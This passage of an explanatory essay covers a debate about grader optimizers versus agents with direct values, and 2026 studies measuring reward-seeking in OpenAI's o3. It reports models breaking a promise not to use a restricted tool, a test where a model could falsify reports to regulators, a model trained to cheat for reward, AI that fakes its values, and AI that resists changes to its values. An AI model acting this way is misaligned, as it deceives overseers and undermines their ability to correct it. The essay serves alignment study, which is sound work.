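People consider a few plausible plans that come to mind, not every possible plan. A commenter compared the brain to an image generator that starts from a model of what pictures usually look like and adjusts its output toward a request. The commenter expected the brain to produce nonsense if it dropped its sense of what plans usually look like and just maximized the answer to "does this accomplish the goal?" Foster agreed that sampling and argmax produce very different results.

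Another commenter argued that they are nearly the same. Let *p(x)* be the probability that a plan *x* would ordinarily come to mind, and *u(x)* its score. Suppose the agent can choose a new set of probabilities *π*, but pays a cost for departing from the old ones. It maximizes

E*<sub>π</sub>*[*u(x)*] − KL(*π* ‖ *p*),

where the first term is the average score and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *π* has moved from *p*. The solution is to make *π(x)* proportional to *p(x)* · *e*<sup>*u(x)*</sup>. So an agent that samples from its usual plans, with a tilt toward high scores, is also maximizing something.

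A third commenter replied with the example of using the language model GPT-3 to write a 600-token essay praising a company (tokens are words or pieces of words). Sampling an essay from the model should give a reasonable result. Searching over whole essays for the one with the best score would more likely give the word "good" 600 times, even if the score included the model's own probabilities. There are so many natural essays that each has a tiny probability, and a single repetitive text can score higher than any of them.

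The example doesn't refute the mathematics, which concerns choosing a distribution of essays rather than the single best essay. Foster accepted that sampling solves a maximization problem over distributions, but that doesn't mean each sample is the best one found by a search over samples.

How much protection this gives depends on how the agent uses the score. In the earlier example, one plan in a million is a blackboard plan. If the score is only a pass mark, this works like quantilizing, and the agent rarely picks a blackboard plan. Under the formula above, a plan that starts out a million times less likely than another becomes equally likely to be chosen once its score is about 14 points higher. The blackboard plan scores millions of points higher, so the agent would choose it almost every time. Sampling helps value-child only if scores like that can't outweigh his sense of what a normal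 plan is. A commenter added that this sense has to come from somewhere, and that updating it toward whatever has scored well in the past could bring the original problem back.

### Cults and ruinous ideologies

Wei Dai pointed out that people already plan the way Turner recommends. They consider a few options, steer their own thinking and don't want to be fooled. But they still fall for scams, and they fairly often invent or join cults and crazy ideologies.

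Turner replied that most of these cases involve an adversary, because other people have worked to make the ideas persuasive, and that value-child would also be in trouble if an adversary targeted him. Wei Dai thought this explained some cases, perhaps Scientology, but that many destructive belief systems come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner accepted that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed, and added that major religions have presumably evolved to spread, even if nobody designed them to. But he didn't think this affected his original point that a grader optimizer will seek out the worst inputs to its grader.

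Wei Dai also compared the problem to charitable grantmaking. Funders choose among many proposals, some from people trying to win them over, and they try to make their evaluation harder to fool rather than concluding that grantmaking is hopeless. Turner agreed that funders should do this, since they live in a world with other people. But he said it would be foolish to design a system from scratch and fill it with applicants who care only about the funders' ratings.

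Wei Dai still worried about scale. Humans, the existing example of shard-based agents with human values, search only a little, yet they already come up with dangerous ideas often enough to harm whole societies. An AI as capable as a society might have to search as much as a society does, in unfamiliar territory where bad ideas could be more common. Value-child's wish not to be fooled makes any one thought less likely to fool him, but he would have far more thoughts. Wei Dai proposed working out what correct reasoning is, so that people and their AIs could safely think any thought, or at least know which ones to avoid.

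## Whether the value itself can be instilled

Turner stipulates that the mother can make her son care about hard work. Wei Dai asked, not entirely rhetorically, how she would do it. Turner didn't know how to do it perfectly, but he inferred that it's possible because some people do care about hard work for its own sake. In principle, someone could find whatever makes those people decide as they do and transplant it into the boy. Turner admitted that this is unrealistic, but so is making a boy care only about his mother's ratings, and the thought experiment only requires a kind of mind that could exist. He suggested that a real mother could give her son M&Ms and praise when he works hard and behaves well, make clear that this is why he is getting them, and show him exciting stories whose heroes also work hard and behave well.

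Another commenter pointed out that a child raised this way to care about hard work has to generalize beyond what his mother shows him, and two children could generalize differently while both staying consistent with her guidance. Human children usually end up with stable enough values, perhaps because their brains are built so alike. The commenter thought the alignment problem for an AI is to get it to learn the right generalization out of all the possible ones.

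### Almost-value-child

In the comments on *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Shah described almost-value-child, a boy who picks the wrong value. He values doing challenging things that require hard work, so he enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He isn't tricking anyone, and he is doing well by his own standard.

Shah wanted to know why the mother would get value-child and not this boy. In nearly all the alignment proposals he thinks could help, people supply information about what is good, and this information influences which plans the AI favors. The mother supplies it to both of her possible sons. Because a capable AI selects strongly among plans, a small error in passing on the information can lead to a very bad plan. A grader optimizer might trick its grader, while a values-executing agent might have values that differ from the intended ones.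 Shah complained that Turner had examined only the danger of the first design and then recommended the second.

Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. His example of a candy shard is made up of many small rules, one of which makes a hungry person salivate on hearing the word "candy". Someone who lost that rule would still value candy, as would someone whose rule took slightly less hunger to set off. Turner also imagines two students. One cares a little more about grades and practices test-taking tricks, and the other cares more about learning and forgets quizzes because he is reading extra physics. Both will probably do well at school. Turner uses his two diamond fanatics, who disagree about pink and white, to argue that such differences can stay harmless even in a superintelligence.

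A value can fail badly in some situations without ruining the outcome. Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive toward his wife. If he knows this and isn't already in the house, he'll stay away from it and try to get rid of the impulse.

Shah was worried that designers would reward the wrong thing by mistake. He hadn't said that values must be perfect, and he wasn't worried about a missing rule. Designers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced them, which would give the AI a shard that favors pictures. Or they might reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which led to diamonds at the time, and the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner had stressed that an agent's values direct its planning, which doesn't work against them. For Shah, this makes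 a wrong value dangerous, because the AI will use all its planning ability to get pictures or quartz.

Turner's examples suggest that a value can tolerate only so much error. He says that if every reference to candy in the candy shard became a reference to flowers, the person would probably have a strange flower value and eat flowers when hungry. The agents that want pink or white diamonds both value diamonds, but the AI that loves pictures doesn't. Deleting a value's peripheral rules is weak evidence about how often training will get its central concept wrong.

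Shah also thought that an AI with his own values would do about as well as one with an idealized version of them, meaning roughly what he would want after much more reflection. Turner took this as evidence that values-executing agents tolerate imperfection. But Shah's reason was that a careful, reflective and very powerful agent will try to do what its own idealized values recommend, and will probably succeed. An AI that values pictures of diamonds could reflect just as carefully and end up with a more refined version of that same value.

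Turner proposed teaching an AI to value diamonds by taking a model that has already learned a great deal about the world and rewarding it when it collects diamonds. He granted that this leaves real open questions. Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, doubts that the AI would end up with a diamond shard at all, and expects that even if it did, it would probably prefer a universe tiled with something that isn't actually diamond. Another commenter feared that, by default, training would produce a child who only pretends to have the values his mother wants.

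### One requirement or two

Foster thought that this danger applied to both designs, so it didn't count against value-child in particular. He began with an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end behave identically until someone moves the coin. So designers have to care about what an agent's decisions depend on, as well as what it has done so far.

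To build an AI that values diamonds, Foster said, the designers need to make its decisions depend on whether a plan will produce diamonds. To build a grader optimizer, they need to make its decisions depend on what the grader will output, and they also need a grader that the AI can't exploit. Each AI also has to understand the thing it is supposed to care about, but Foster saw no particular reason why "diamond" would be harder to learn than "the grader". Even if it were, he expected the extra difficulty to be far smaller than the difficulty of finding an unexploitable grader.

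He also denied that designers would have to spell out the value precisely. People have trained an agent to do a backflip by giving it feedback, without defining a backflip. In Foster's view, their judgments gave the agent the direct goal of doing one.

Another commenter expressed Foster's point as a sum. If *d*<sub>instill</sub> is the difficulty of giving an AI the intended goal and *d*<sub>evaluate</sub> is the difficulty of building a sound evaluation, then the difficulty of building a values-executing agent is *d*<sub>instill</sub>, and that of building a grader optimizer is *d*<sub>instill</sub> + *d*<sub>evaluate</sub>, which is at least as great. Shah answered that once designers have dealt with the first difficulty, the second is close to zero.

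He argues that designers who can't accurately evaluate an AI's plans will probably reward thoughts based on the wrong values, as with the pictures of diamonds, so instilling a value requires accurate evaluation. Designers who can do this already have a robust grader, so anyone who solves Foster's one problem has solved both.

Shah himself called this argument very loose, noting that evaluation that is 80% of the way to being accurate might be enough to instill a value, while a grader optimizer might need more than 99%. Turner had a reason to expect such a gap. To instill a love of diamonds, designers have to reward the AI correctly in the situations it meets during training, until it is smart enough to steer its own training. A grader has to correctly evaluate every plan the AI can imagine. If Turner is right, a judge who is good enough for training may be far from good enough for a grader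 optimizer, and Shah's second step fails. However, the lighter requirement helps only if the AI acquires the right value before it starts to steer its training, because after that it will protect whatever value it has.

Shah also challenged Foster to describe a grader optimizer's failure that Shah couldn't match with a story about a values-executing agent. As an example, he used an AI version of Bill that alters its own brain to feel that it has lots of diamonds. In Shah's matching story, the AI sees diamonds whenever it gets a reward, comes to care about seeing them, and alters its brain so that it always sees them. The match shows that both designs can end in the same disaster, but not that they are equally likely to.

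Turner later tried to summarize where he and Shah differed by guessing how hard each of them considered each task.

| Task | Design | Turner | Shah, in Turner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI the intended motive | Grader optimizer | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Giving the AI the intended motive | Values-executing agent | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results once the AI has that motive | Grader optimizer | Extremely hard | Very hard |
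| Getting good results once the AI has that motive | Values-executing agent | Hard | Hard |

Turner thought the main disagreement was in the first two rows, about whether one motive is harder to instill than the other. Even in his own column, he never rates the values-executing agent as easy. An AI that really cares about diamonds still has to make good decisions about them, which Turner calls hard.

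Shah also didn't rule out graders because people may not know what they want an AI to value. Someone who trains an AI to love diamonds has to decide in advance that diamonds are better than sapphires. A grader that is uncertain which is better can give its highest rating to a plan that helps it find out. Shah was thinking of tasks such as doing some scientific research and nothing else, or helping people with the philosophy they would need to work out their own goals. He expected a third design to suit these tasks best, but if he had to choose between the two, he would choose the grader optimizer. Foster agreed that such flexibility is useful but thought it could be part of a value. For example, an AI that values helping people who are hurt has to find out what would help them.

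### What training produces

The top row of Turner's table fits what he expected training to produce. He told Shah that methods such as debate and amplification would in practice produce agents with direct goals, and that people would "thankfully" not get grader optimizers. He had explained why in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", which argued that rewards can shape an agent that never comes to want reward, or even to think about it. For the same reason, he thought an AI was relatively unlikely to tamper with its own reward.

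Researchers have since looked for signs of the opposite, that a model has learned to seek high evaluations. Value-child and evaluation-child can't be told apart by watching them do homework while their mother's ratings are sound. A better test is to change what a child believes his mother rates highly and see whether his behavior changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, ran a similar test on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

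The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of programming and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much more often the first copy used the style. A large difference means the model favors the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents gave the two parties opposite preferences because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. The researchers used training documents because a model might disbelieve a claim in its instructions or recognize it as a test.

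They applied this method to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), averages the results of 14 coding tests. Later versions favored the grader more over users and developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, how much the model favored one over the other changed comparatively little during the run.

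In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without it. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and 24% of the time if it had learned that graders reward honesty and leadership wants the task finished. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. Before reading any documents, the late version had also broken the promise about 87% of the time, so the belief that graders reward honesty is what changed its behavior. A second honesty test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

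The researchers also checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy sided most with the one it was trained to please. Redwood Research had trained another version of the model to cheat for reward, and it had a difference of 86 percentage points in the grader's favor, compared with 33 for the original model.

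These results suggest that this run moved o3 toward evaluation-child. Nobody had tried to make o3 care about its grader, so the results count against Turner's expectation that people wouldn't get such agents. They don't contradict his claim that reward need not become an agent's goal, and the early version was much less sensitive to the grader.

A model that sides with a grader in a test may still care about other things. In tests for reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the two o3 versions acted to please a grader in 39 to 42% of cases. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the situation, so a model might think about graders when it is programming but not when it is chatting. They also don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as keeping developers from modifying it. Only the first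 could be a grader optimizer in Turner's sense, while the second is closer to the child who pretends. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

Reinforcement learning may favor a habit of pleasing the grader, because working out what the grader wants is useful in almost every training task, while most other habits are useful in only a few. Suppose each training episode multiplies by 1.1 the odds of any habit that would have earned a reward in it, and pleasing the grader starts out a thousand times less likely than a habit suited to one kind of task. After 100 episodes of that task, both habits have grown equally, so pleasing the grader is still a thousand times less likely. If the 100 episodes are instead spread evenly over ten kinds of task, the specialized habit grows only 2.6-fold, while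 pleasing the grader grows almost 14,000-fold and ends up about five times more likely.

On this reasoning, more varied training favors habits that are rewarded everywhere, such as pleasing the grader. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very unlikely. These predictions come from simplified mathematics, and the o3 study didn't test them, since it followed a single run and didn't compare more and less varied training.

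Similar mathematics also supports Shah's worry about pictures of diamonds. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which reward depended only on an action's quality, but a trait that tended to accompany quality still became more common. A trait that none of the available actions displayed couldn't spread. If pretty, transparent rocks usually accompany diamonds in training, a taste for them can grow without anyone meaning to reward it.

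Højmark and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, penalizing a model whenever it sides with the grader against its developers, may only teach it what graders reward in that situation and leave its preferences unchanged. The mother's M&Ms carry the same risk. Her son could learn to care about hard work or about whatever gets him M&Ms, and he would behave the same way in either case while she is watching.

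In a later, undated comment on *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner wrote that he had reread the essay and was still excited about it as a "medium-sized insight" into how agents think. He said that it sometimes applies to humans and may eventually apply to language models trained or prompted to act as agents.
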